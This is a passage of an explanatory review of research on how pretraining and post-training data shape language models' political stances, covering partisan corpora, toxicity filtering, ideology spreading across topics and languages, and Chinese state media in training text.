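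All these correlations are based on the same 32 cases, so simply subtracting one from another doesn't give a reliable comparison. Xu and colleagues instead used the Williams test, which accounts for how similar the two things being compared are to each other. Both Olmo models and GPT-4o were significantly closer to Dolma and two similar corpora than to the human groups.

The match was far from complete. A correlation of 0.63 means that the text accounts for about 40% of the variation in the model's answers from case to case, and a correlation of 0.57 means about 32%. Other models fitted the pattern less well:

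- Llama 3 70B had correlations of 0.53 with RedPajama, a public corpus that stands in for its training data, and 0.48 with Democratic respondents. The test found no significant difference between them.
- T0, an older model, had a significant correlation only with the public as a whole. Even so, the test could not show that it was closer to the public than to its training text.
- BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, had no significant correlation with any of the three corpora that most of the other models resembled.

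The corpora Xu and colleagues examined were in English, and they suggest that BLOOMZ may have picked up different views from text in other languages. This is plausible because Alali and colleagues found that models reversed their stance between languages in 36.7% of the cases they compared. A multilingual model may have no single body of text to follow, because the majority view in one language can be a minority view in another.

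### Could the match come from the scoring?

The most serious doubt about the court study is whether it measured the text accurately, because it used a language model, Llama 3, to rate the documents. If Llama 3's own biases affected its ratings, or if it misinterpreted a question in the same way as the other models, the documents would appear closer to the models' stances than they are. The public's answers would not contain this error, so the comparison would be biased towards the text.

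Some of the ratings look odd. The documents about Donald Trump's tax records averaged about 1.5, which would mean that they strongly opposed letting prosecutors obtain the records. This is surprising because about 85% of Democrats agreed that prosecutors could obtain them, and Dolma contains more left-leaning than right-leaning text. Perhaps Llama 3 sometimes rated a document as "against" because it was hostile to Trump, regardless of which position it supported. The high rating for life sentences for juveniles is also surprising, given Dolma's left-leaning text.

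The researchers checked the ratings against human judgement. On a sample of documents, Llama 3's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a person's, while two people reached 0.76 with each other. That is respectable overall, but the sample had at most 80 documents for 32 cases, or two to three per case, which is too few to detect whether the model had confused the two sides of a particular case. Repeatedly leaving out a fifth of the documents barely changed the averages, but this test would not expose a mistake the model made on nearly all of them.

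The search terms could also bias the results. Searching for the names of the parties is likely to find news reports and legal commentary, and to miss forum threads in which people argue about abortion or guns without naming a case. For a case about a federal ban on one method of abortion, the keywords included "partial birth abortion", a term that opponents of the method popularised. A search for that phrase will probably find more of their writing. Such wording also affects models. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), replacing one camp's terms with the other's changed the stance that models expressed, and sometimes reversed it.

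These problems weaken the result but do not fully account for it. Random rating errors would normally make the correlation with the text smaller, so only errors that the rating model shares with the tested models could have inflated it. Human readers could determine whether they did by rating a few dozen documents for each case.

### Text from pretraining or from later training?

Neither comparison shows when a model acquired its stances. Xu and colleagues tested only assistants. They found no correlation between the Olmo models' stances and their post-training data. But only 15 of the 32 cases had relevant documents in the example answers, and only 10 had any in the preference data, so the check could easily have missed an effect.

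The policy comparison offers more direct evidence that pretraining matters, because the Olmo 3 base model already leaned the same way as its later versions. The base model's stances had a correlation of 0.91 with the text from the end of pretraining, almost as high as the 0.96 between the next version's stances and its example answers. Since the example answers lean the same way as the pretraining text, an assistant's stances alone are not enough to tell which of the two it follows.

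However, a model's attitudes towards countries can shift in post-training. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven base models with the chat models built from them, using forced choices in scenarios about 28 pairs of countries. After post-training, six of the seven shifted towards their developer's country or region. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had no significant preference for or against China as a base model, but in the chat version the odds of a choice favourable to China were about 18 to 1.

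Two things may reconcile these findings. A base model can score neutral because it has no preference or because it did not understand the task well enough to show one. The topics also differ, and developers may pay more attention to how a chatbot describes their own government than to its views on spending restraint. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, likewise found that a model's origin was the better predictor of its bias on American governance and foreign policy. Comparing models by origin does not isolate the effect of post-training, though, since developers in different countries may also choose different pretraining text.

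### Which parties' language is easier to predict

Lerner and Yvon measured perplexity on sentences from party manifestos and speeches from national parliaments, so their study does not depend on a base model's answers. They matched the parties' texts for length because longer passages are easier to predict per character.

To combine results from different countries, they ranked five party families in each of ten languages by how easy each was to predict, from 0 points for the hardest to 4 for the easiest. If no family were consistently easier to predict than another, each would average 2.

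| Base model | Left | Social democratic | Liberal | Conservative | Nationalist and radical right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.1 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

Social democrats were the easiest to predict and nationalists the hardest. The ranking in between does not follow the political spectrum, since conservatives were easier to predict than liberals or parties further to the left.

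Speeches in the European Parliament show even more clearly that this is not a simple preference for the left. Lerner and Yvon used a collection with every sentence available in 21 languages, so differences in the languages the groups speak cannot distort the comparison. The table gives the perplexity for the Llama 3.1 8B base model (lower means easier to predict).

| Group in the European Parliament, 2009–2011 | Perplexity |
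|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 25.1 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 25.2 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy (Eurosceptic right) | 25.4 |
| United Left | 27.7 |
| Liberals | 29.1 |
| Greens | 30.1 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 30.2 |
| Members without a group | 30.8 |

The two largest groups are the easiest to predict, which suggests that familiarity helps. Their members gave many of the speeches, and, as Lerner and Yvon acknowledge, the models' training data may well include records of the Parliament. But size does not explain why a small Eurosceptic group was almost as easy to predict. Approval does not explain it either, unless the model favours Eurosceptics over Greens, which would conflict with the environmental stances that Ceron and colleagues measured in other models.

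The size of the gaps is another reason to doubt that they measure a stance. Under the same Llama model, the gap between manifesto passages from Portugal's Socialist Party and the far-right party Chega is 24 bits. Each bit doubles the odds, so if a preference for the Socialists' claims caused the whole gap, the model would have to assign those claims about 17 million times the probability of Chega's. In the earlier example of 60 documents for one position and 25 for the other, the preference accounts for only 1.3 bits. Most of the gap must therefore come from subject matter and style. In the Portuguese parliament, speeches by the small left-wing party Livre even took slightly more bits on average than Chega's, 678 compared with 675.

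Unfamiliar language can still put a party at a disadvantage. Groups in the European Parliament whose speeches were harder for a base model to predict (higher perplexity) also tended to get worse translations from the assistant version of the model. The rank correlation between perplexity and a standard measure of translation quality was −0.88 for one Qwen model but only −0.43 for Gemma, and each figure is based on eight groups. So a model may represent a party's argument less accurately without opposing it.

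Researchers could measure a base model's stance by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two versions of the same sentence, one in favour of a policy and one against it. The subject and style would stay nearly the same, so the claim itself would account for much more of the difference in probability.

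## What do partisan forums and flame wars teach a model?

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran what seems to be the first controlled experiment on whether changing the training text changes a model's stances. They continued pretraining existing models on partisan text, then measured the models' political leanings again.

### Six partisan corpora

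The researchers built six collections of similar size, from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sources on Reddit and news sites. For news, they followed the ratings of AllSides, a company that classifies outlets by political lean. For Reddit, they used existing lists of left- and right-leaning forums, and took their "centre" collection from forums that aren't about politics. They also removed posts that a hate-speech classifier flagged.

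They trained both GPT-2, which writes text, and RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, on each collection. To measure RoBERTa's politics, they put each of the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test into a prompt that ended "I ___ with this statement". They then compared the total probability of words such as "agree" and "endorse" with that of words such as "disagree" and "refute". GPT-2 wrote replies to the propositions, and another model judged whether each reply agreed. The test converts the answers into a social score, from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), and an economic score, from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

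Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right, but most of the shifts were small. The large exception was RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit text. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 and news text changed it by 0.64. News text changed its economic score more, by 0.90 compared with 0.61 for Reddit text. Feng and colleagues suggest that forum users argue more about social issues, while news outlets report more on the economy.

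The average of 1.60 is hard to interpret. Left-leaning Reddit alone moved the social score by 6.00, so the average size of the shifts from the three Reddit collections would have to be at least 2.00. Perhaps shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled in the reported figure. Either way, a single collection could account for much of the gap between Reddit and news.

Feng and colleagues also tried to make RoBERTa extremely partisan by training it on more of the text and for longer. Its economic score stayed near the centre, and its social score moved somewhat but remained far from the extremes of 10 and −10. Most of the models ended up further from the centre when trained on text written after Donald Trump took office in January 2017 than when trained on earlier text.

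These are small models from 2019, and the Political Compass Test has the faults that Röttger and colleagues later documented. Filling a single blank between "I" and "with this statement" also doesn't let a model acknowledge the dispute. The direction of the shifts is good evidence that partisan text can change a model's stances, but their size is weak evidence of how much the same forums affect a modern model, where they make up a small part of trillions of training tokens.

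### The effect on moderation

Feng and colleagues also tested the models on hate speech detection, a practical task that doesn't depend on the questionnaire. They trained the original RoBERTa and its left- and right-leaning versions on the same examples, so the models differed only in the partisan text from the earlier stage. The table gives each version's score out of 100, by the group the hate speech targeted.

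| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

The left-leaning versions were better at detecting hate speech against minorities, while right-leaning versions had the best scores for Christians, men and white people. Most of the gaps were only one to three points, though, and the pattern has exceptions, such as the version trained on right-leaning Reddit, which was the worst of the four at detecting hate speech against men.

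On a second task, detecting false claims, each side's models were stricter with the other side's media. Both right-leaning versions failed to flag a false statement by Trump that crime was reaching record levels, and both left-leaning versions failed to flag a false statement by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint, Michigan. Overall accuracy was 88.8% for the original model and 86.0% after training on right-leaning Reddit, the lowest of the five models.

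Combining the partisan versions raised accuracy on false claims to 90.9%, from 88.6% for the best single version. In earlier experiments by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, pooling chatbots had not helped, because the chatbots tended to make the same mistakes. Training on opposing text seems to have made the partisan versions' mistakes different enough for some of them to cancel out.

### Politics that spreads to other topics

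Most later experiments trained models on example answers instead of raw forum text, so they show how easily post-training can shift a model's political stances but provide only indirect evidence about pretraining. Most surprisingly, the shift usually extends beyond the topic of the examples.

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write left- and right-leaning answers to about 6,000 questions on six topics. They then trained Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 answers from one side of one topic, leaving out questions that overlapped with the other topics. After training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 also leaned strongly right on science. As few as 100 examples shifted the models' leanings across topics, and the effect persisted when partisan answers made up only 2% of the training examples.

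Those answers were openly one-sided, though they named no parties. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used much milder material. They trained GPT-4.1 on 200 answers to economics questions, written in dry academic prose and factually defensible, that emphasized either free markets or the opposite case. A judge model then scored its replies on other subjects from 0 to 1. The right-leaning answers moved the average 0.19 to the right, and the left-leaning ones moved it 0.17 to the left. The shifts extended to criminal justice, the environment and even taste. Training on answers that recommended country music, with no political content, also moved the model right.

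Graham and colleagues checked that the judge wasn't producing the result. Judges from three other model families gave almost the same pattern, and so did a test in which the model picked A or B. The effect was much smaller in Gemma 3 12B, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left, so its size depends heavily on the model. Mixing the economics answers with an equal number of generic ones weakened the effect but did not remove it. The left-leaning model was still significantly shifted in all ten categories tested, and the right-leaning model in two.

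They also compared training with prompting by putting five of the economics answers into the untrained model's prompt. Its answers about economics moved nearly as far as the trained model's, but its answers on other subjects moved much less, particularly to the right. So the untrained model already associated the economic views with wider politics to some extent, and training strengthened the association.

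If next-word prediction teaches a model each ideology as a connected set of views, training it on a few hundred answers from one camp may make that camp's views its default on every topic. Graham and colleagues likewise suggest that the model infers an identity from the answers, though they say the cause remains unknown.

Research on models' internal activations fits this account. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used text from the US Congress to find a single direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic language. Scoring one passage from each party along this direction correctly identifies which is which 94.5% of the time. Pushing the activations along this direction while the model wrote changed the output and sometimes reversed its stance.

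Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause in individual neurons, the small units that make up a model's layers. They trained left- and right-leaning versions of four models on each of Chen and colleagues' six topics and recorded which neurons differed most between the two sides. About 4% of neurons differed on every topic (shared neurons), and under 1% differed only on particular topics (topic-specific neurons). When the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from a right-leaning version into the original model, its answers moved right on all the topics. Copying the topic-specific neurons' activations mainly affected answers on the corresponding topic.

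They then froze the general neurons during training and report that this reduced the spread to other topics by about 20%. For Llama 3.1 8B, that figure matches the average absolute fall of 0.21 in their measure of spread, from 0.63 to 0.42, which is a relative reduction of about a third. The reduction ranged from nearly half after training on crime to 8% after training on science. Most of the spread remained, so these neurons are at best part of the explanation. The judge had to label every answer left or right, which hid any answers that gave both sides.

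### Politics that spreads to other languages

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found that changing a model's political opinions through training in English also changed the opinions it expressed in German and Spanish. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Phi-3.5 on statements from English-language party manifestos, each paired with a preferred and a rejected answer. To move a model left, for example, they marked "agree" as the preferred answer to a left-wing statement and "disagree" as the preferred answer to a right-wing one.

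The researchers then asked the models about 239 policy statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The models' stances shifted almost equally in all five languages, although the training text was only in English. The main exception was Llama's stance on the welfare state after right-wing training, which differed significantly between languages. When the models wrote short political summaries instead of choosing an answer, nearly all of them still leaned left, but those with right-wing training leaned left the least.

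This seems to conflict with the finding by Alali and colleagues that models often reverse their stance when the language of the question changes. The topics may explain the difference, since welfare and taxation divide people within each country in similar ways, while a territorial dispute divides one language community from another. Weeber and colleagues also tested only Western European languages, all with plenty of training text. They could not tell whether the opinions spread because English dominates the models or because the models represent all five languages in a similar way.

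If pretraining works the same way, the politics of English-language forums could affect answers to people who have never read them. These experiments didn't test that, because they used preference training, which pushes a model towards an answer much more directly than forum text does.

### Filtering out abuse

Feng and colleagues filtered out hateful posts before training, as many developers do. Such filters usually target "toxicity", meaning insults, threats, profanity and attacks on people's identity. The standard tool, Perspective API, scores toxicity with a model trained on human ratings of online comments.

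Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of such filters in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* by training models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on differently filtered text. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output, but they were also the worst at recognising toxicity after further training on that task. A strict toxicity filter, which left 61% of the text, lowered average performance on question answering by 2.7%. The smaller amount of text alone doesn't explain this drop, because a quality filter that left only 46% raised performance by 0.7%. Removing the least toxic 8% of the text raised it by 1.7%.

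Longpre and colleagues also removed one type of source at a time from the Pile, the corpus behind Pythia. Removing social sources, such as forums, barely changed how toxic the models were, but these made up only 1.2% of the corpus, and a larger share might have mattered more. Removing books lowered the toxicity of the models' output more than removing any other source of similar size. Books contain a good deal of profanity and sex, which the tool scores as toxic even when nobody is attacking anyone.

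Filters can also change how well the corpus represents different groups. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods they describe. The filters reduced harmful content but made groups vulnerable to discrimination even more under-represented. In a dispute about one of these groups, a filter against abuse may therefore remove some of the text that mentions the group.

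### Adding it back

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suspected that a model needs to see abuse in order to learn what abuse is, and that knowing this would make it easier to correct later. They based the idea on how models store information. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions it uses for different features overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of feature i as

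E(i) = the largest |v(i) · v(j)| over all other features j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if a feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In tiny models with four dimensions and twelve features, features that were rare in the training data were the most entangled, and they became less so as the researchers added examples. Changing an entangled feature also disturbs the features it overlaps with, so a model that has seen little abuse might be hard to correct without damage.

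The researchers tested this by training Olmo models with one billion parameters from scratch. Every model received the same amount of text from C4, a filtered web corpus. They then added text from 4chan, which is notorious for abuse, raising its share from zero to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice.

Probes could identify toxic statements from the activations slightly better in the model whose training data was 25% 4chan text than in the model trained without any. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but more of the model's attention heads became very good at the task. Steering, the main method of correction, relies on these heads. It finds the direction that separates toxic from harmless text in the 30 most useful heads, and pushes the activations away from toxicity while the model writes.

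The table compares the model trained without 4chan text to the one trained with 10% 4chan text. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and are based on replies to prompts about minority groups. Loss is measured on ordinary web text, so an increase means the correction made the model somewhat worse at predicting that text.

| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
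|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Before correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained on cleaner data, but it was less toxic after any of the corrections. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the cleaner one, but weak steering was enough to make it less toxic than the strongly steered cleaner model, and did far less damage.

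With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%, then rose again, though it stayed below that of the model with no 4chan text. For the two kinds of further training, the best share was between 10% and 15%. Li and colleagues treat 10% as specific to their small models and advise developers to find the right amount by experiment. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Extra text alone seems unlikely to explain why toxicity in particular became easier to correct, but a comparison with the same amount of extra harmless text would have been useful.

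### From insults to disputed claims

Li and colleagues did not test whether their result carries over from tone to claims, and they name other features as a subject for future work. Their 4chan text came from a board called Politically Incorrect, so it must have contained many political claims along with the insults, but they tested for toxicity and general ability, not political stance. If the result did carry over, developers could leave conspiracy theories and propaganda in the corpus and rely on post-training to handle them.

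The entanglement argument applies to any rare feature, which is a reason to expect some carry-over. A model trained on very few examples of arguments against vaccines might not recognise them in a user's question, and it would be harder to train to answer them well.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. After further training, one filtered model learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as an unfiltered one. They suggest that filtering made this later control easier because the model only had to tell words it had trained on from words it hadn't. Toxicity is harder to recognise because it consists largely of ordinary words in an abusive context.

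Most political disputes resemble toxicity in this respect, since people on both sides of the abortion debate, for example, use much the same vocabulary. Rathi and Radford also found that models trained without medical text could identify such text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. By analogy, a model that had never read one side's arguments might still recognise that a question is about abortion but struggle to tell the positions apart. A filter might more cleanly remove a conspiracy theory that, like medicine, has its own names and jargon. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) similarly reports that filtering gave lasting protection against unwanted scientific knowledge but not against toxicity or attempts to comply with harmful requests.

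A more basic difficulty is that developers need to know which direction to correct a model in. Almost everyone wants a chatbot to be less abusive, so Li and colleagues could push in one direction and call the result an improvement. On climate change, a developer could likewise push towards the scientific evidence. On abortion or the Kuril Islands, pushing a model away from one camp moves it towards another. Adding more text from one camp would also make that camp's claims more probable before any correction, just as 4chan text made the uncorrected models more toxic. Later training would then have to undo that effect claim by claim.

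Developers could instead rewrite abusive text. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes using Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from the same 4chan board, aiming to remove the abuse and keep the useful information. This assumes that tone can be separated from content, but the content includes false and one-sided claims. Rewriting could even give these claims more influence, since models in the experiments with newspapers and social media tended to favour claims written in a more formal style.

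### Polite but partisan

But the tone of training text can sometimes affect a model's beliefs. In another experiment, Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on accurate answers to 100 questions about food safety. One set of answers was in a plain scientific style, and the other had the same content in the style of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. On health questions, the plain version made the model slightly more sceptical of pseudoscience, by 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, while the wellness version made it more credulous by 0.48.

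Part of that gap probably reflects the judge's reaction to the style, because the wellness version also raised the score by 0.27 on control questions unrelated to science. But the model's behaviour also changed. Its score for pushing back when users expressed dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. All the facts in its training data were correct, so the style alone must have linked the model to a kind of writer who is less likely to object.

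Positions can also harden while the tone softens. Wang and colleagues compared r/politics comments from the three months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using the same months a year earlier to account for seasonal changes. Liberal authors' comments became more liberal and conservative authors' became more conservative. The change was large enough to move a typical author into the most extreme 30% of their own side. Over the same period, toxicity fell enough to move a typical comment to about the 20th percentile.

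Wang and colleagues attribute the rise in partisanship to people using chatbots to write comments. Comments that looked machine-assisted tended to echo the post they were replying to, which strengthened agreement between people on the same side more than it softened disagreement between opponents. The rise was also concentrated among less active users, whose comments showed the strongest signs of machine help. Comments that looked human became more civil too, so the researchers suggest that the forum's norms changed.

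The evidence that any single comment was written with machine help is weak. The detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being written by a human, although more than half of the sample predates ChatGPT, so at best it can show which comments look more machine-like than others. Chatbots also tend to write long, formal comments, which may contain more of the congressional phrases the study counts even if the commenters' views are no more extreme.

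The study examines how people and chatbots write on a forum, not what a model learns from training on one. It matters for training because posts written after 2022 can end up in later corpora. If those posts are more partisan and more polite than earlier ones, a toxicity filter will let more of them through, and a model will be trained on firm positions with fewer of the insults that used to accompany them.

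## Can a source that publishes far more than others tilt a model?

Some governments publish more about themselves than anyone else does and stop others from publishing criticism. A model that matches how often each position appears in its training text could pick up such a government's view of itself, even if its developer never intended that.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies that looked for this effect. Five are about China, where press freedom is among the lowest in the world and researchers can trace some of the state's text. The sixth compares 37 other countries.

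### State text in an open corpus

Waight and colleagues began with two collections of Chinese news, which they call "state-coordinated media". One contains 530,694 articles that party and commercial newspapers published between 2012 and 2022, apparently from scripts that the central government had sent them. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

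They then searched for the same wording in CulturaX, a public corpus drawn from Common Crawl. They counted a document as a match if its five-word sequences had a similarity of at least 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, to those of a state-coordinated article. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. Among pairs just above the threshold, one assistant judged that 86% involved copying, either of one text from the other or of both from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did.

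About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly that rate, but documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions matched at rates from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the name. State wording is therefore much more common in the text that teaches a model about Chinese politics than in Chinese text as a whole.

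The researchers found about 41 documents containing state-coordinated text for every document from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is uneven because it includes state wording from anywhere on the web but only those Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for both in the same way, 0.13% of documents matched Wikipedia's text. By this fairer measure, state-coordinated text was still about 12 times as common.

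Only about 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so blocking official websites would remove only a small part of this text. Most of the documents shared some passages with a state article, often alongside other material, rather than reprinting it in full. The matching text was still in CulturaX even though the corpus had already been deduplicated.

The 1.64% also leaves out much of what the Chinese state publishes. The researchers found higher match rates when they searched for text from the state news agency Xinhua and the evening news on state television. But much of that material is routine reporting, so a match with it is weaker evidence of political messaging.

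### Phrases that commercial models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised state-coordinated text. The researchers picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of that text and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the output at temperature 0 with the real ending.

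The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases closely enough to count as memorised. Those rates were at least as high as the rates for phrases from the ordinary pages. About half of the memorised phrases still qualified under a much stricter definition of a match.

A model might complete a formulaic phrase it has never seen because the phrase can end in only one way. To check this, the researchers measured the entropy of each phrase's endings in a sample of the corpus. The state-coordinated phrases should have been harder to guess than the ordinary phrases, because their endings varied more. Their median entropy was 0.84, against 0.002 for the ordinary phrases, and only 6% had a single observed ending, compared with 44%.

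The result makes it likely that the companies trained their models on state-coordinated text. But it doesn't show that this text changed the models' answers, since a model can complete a slogan and still describe it as a slogan when someone asks about it.

### Adding state text to a model

To test whether training on the scripted articles changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese text. They trained one copy on those articles and another on unscripted articles on similar topics from the same years, published in Chinese newspapers, which the state also controls. A third copy trained on ordinary Chinese web pages that had little or no overlap with the state-coordinated collections.

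Each copy trained on 64,000 passages of up to 512 tokens, and the researchers saved a version after every 6,400. They gave every version the same brief post-training, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to 144 Chinese-language questions about China with those of a model that had received only the post-training. A score of 50% would mean no change.

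After 6,400 passages of scripted news, or at most 3.3 million tokens, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made its answers more favourable, but by less. The table shows how the models answered one of the questions after all 64,000 passages.

| Text added | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
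| Ordinary web pages | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted newspaper articles | No, it has a hybrid system |
| Scripted newspaper articles | No, it is a democracy |

The order was different for some questions. When the researchers asked whether China's local elections are fair, the model trained on ordinary web pages answered yes and wrongly described China as having a multi-party system. The model trained on unscripted news also answered yes, but added that candidates need the government's approval.

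One of the journal's reviewers objected that this experiment does not resemble real training. In a commercial corpus, state text is a small part of the Chinese material and appears alongside neutral and critical writing, whereas the added training stage in this experiment used almost nothing but state text. The researchers acknowledge the related problem that text a model sees late in training tends to affect it more than earlier text.

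Both points are good reasons not to apply the 80% figure to commercial models. They matter less for the comparison between the three copies, because each copy was trained on the same amount of added text at the same late stage. Scripted news had a larger effect than other news on similar topics, and the researchers got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

The shift was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the added text. It carried over most to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese, and less to Korean. English answers also changed, but not as much. Weeber and colleagues, by contrast, found that political opinions spread almost equally among five Western languages, perhaps because those languages share more vocabulary. If commercial models learned from state-coordinated text in a similar way, they should be more favourable to China's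 government in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in Chinese and English

The fourth study tested that prediction. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages, then translated the answers into one language so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which prompt had produced which answer. The assistants chose the answer more favourable to the country, leader or institution in question. On 70 questions about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance.

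Language models then judged the answers to a larger set of questions. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The researchers compared a sample of these judgements with human ones and used it to correct for the judging models' errors. The correction barely changed the estimates.

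These percentages show how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much. They also don't show whether the Chinese answers are too favourable or the English ones too critical.

In the fifth study, Waight and colleagues replaced their own questions with ones people had asked. They took 822 Chinese prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 more questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models they tested were again more favourable in Chinese.

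The researchers estimate that only about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat began with a prompt about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, 46 users wanted the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay, and only 29 wanted information or an opinion. The slant may therefore reach more readers through essays and work documents than through direct answers. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access, so they may not be typical.

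### Thirty-seven other countries

If state control of the press causes the difference in China, other countries with tightly controlled media should show a similar difference. The sixth study covers 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. Most text in Vietnamese or Turkmen, for example, comes from a single media system. Spanish speakers, by contrast, live under many governments, none of which controls most of what they publish.

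The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders, institutions and political systems, both in the national language and in English. They compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, an annual rating by Reporters Without Borders. The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in its own language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed little difference between the languages, and the GPT models tended to be more critical in the national language.

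Other measures of censorship and free expression gave similar results. The link was weaker with a measure of a government's technical ability to censor, which makes sense because some governments that can censor choose not to. However, only ten of the 37 countries fall into the two least free categories, and they differ from Denmark and Finland in much more than press freedom.

### Could something else explain the pattern?

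People may write more warmly about their own country in their own language even without state pressure. The Llama experiment suggests that this could explain part of the gap in China, since ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable. However, those pages had passed through censorship too. Patriotism alone should also produce a similar gap in free countries, but the models there were about equally favourable in both languages or more critical in the national one.

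Some languages might also make a model more positive about everything, perhaps because it writes them less well. A Turkmen prompt should then produce more favourable answers about the United States too. The researchers tested this with questions about the United States and China in all 37 languages and generally did not find the same link with press freedom. Prompts in the languages of countries with less press freedom did produce somewhat more favourable answers about China, which a general tendency to be positive doesn't easily explain. The reason may be that those countries' media report on China approvingly.

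The gap could also come from unusually critical English text. But the pattern was the same when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language instead, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese.

Post-training is harder to rule out. Developers may train their models to give cautious or critical answers mainly in English, which would leave answers in other languages closer to the pretraining text. In the Llama experiment, all the versions had the same post-training, so it cannot explain the differences between them. When the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the effect of the added text shrank but did not disappear. This suggests that post-training in a language can weaken a slant in that language, and that the gap in commercial models may exist partly because so little of their post-training is in Chinese.

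Outsiders cannot run the same test on GPT or Claude. It seems unlikely that American companies deliberately trained their assistants to praise the Communist Party only in Chinese, but a company's choices can have a large effect. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave a more favourable answer than GPT-4o on 99% of the prompts about China, in English as well as Chinese. Bladon and Bent likewise found that Qwen's preference for China appeared only after post-training. A lean that appears in every language may therefore reflect the developer's choices more than the training text, and the opposite may be true of a lean that depends on the language.

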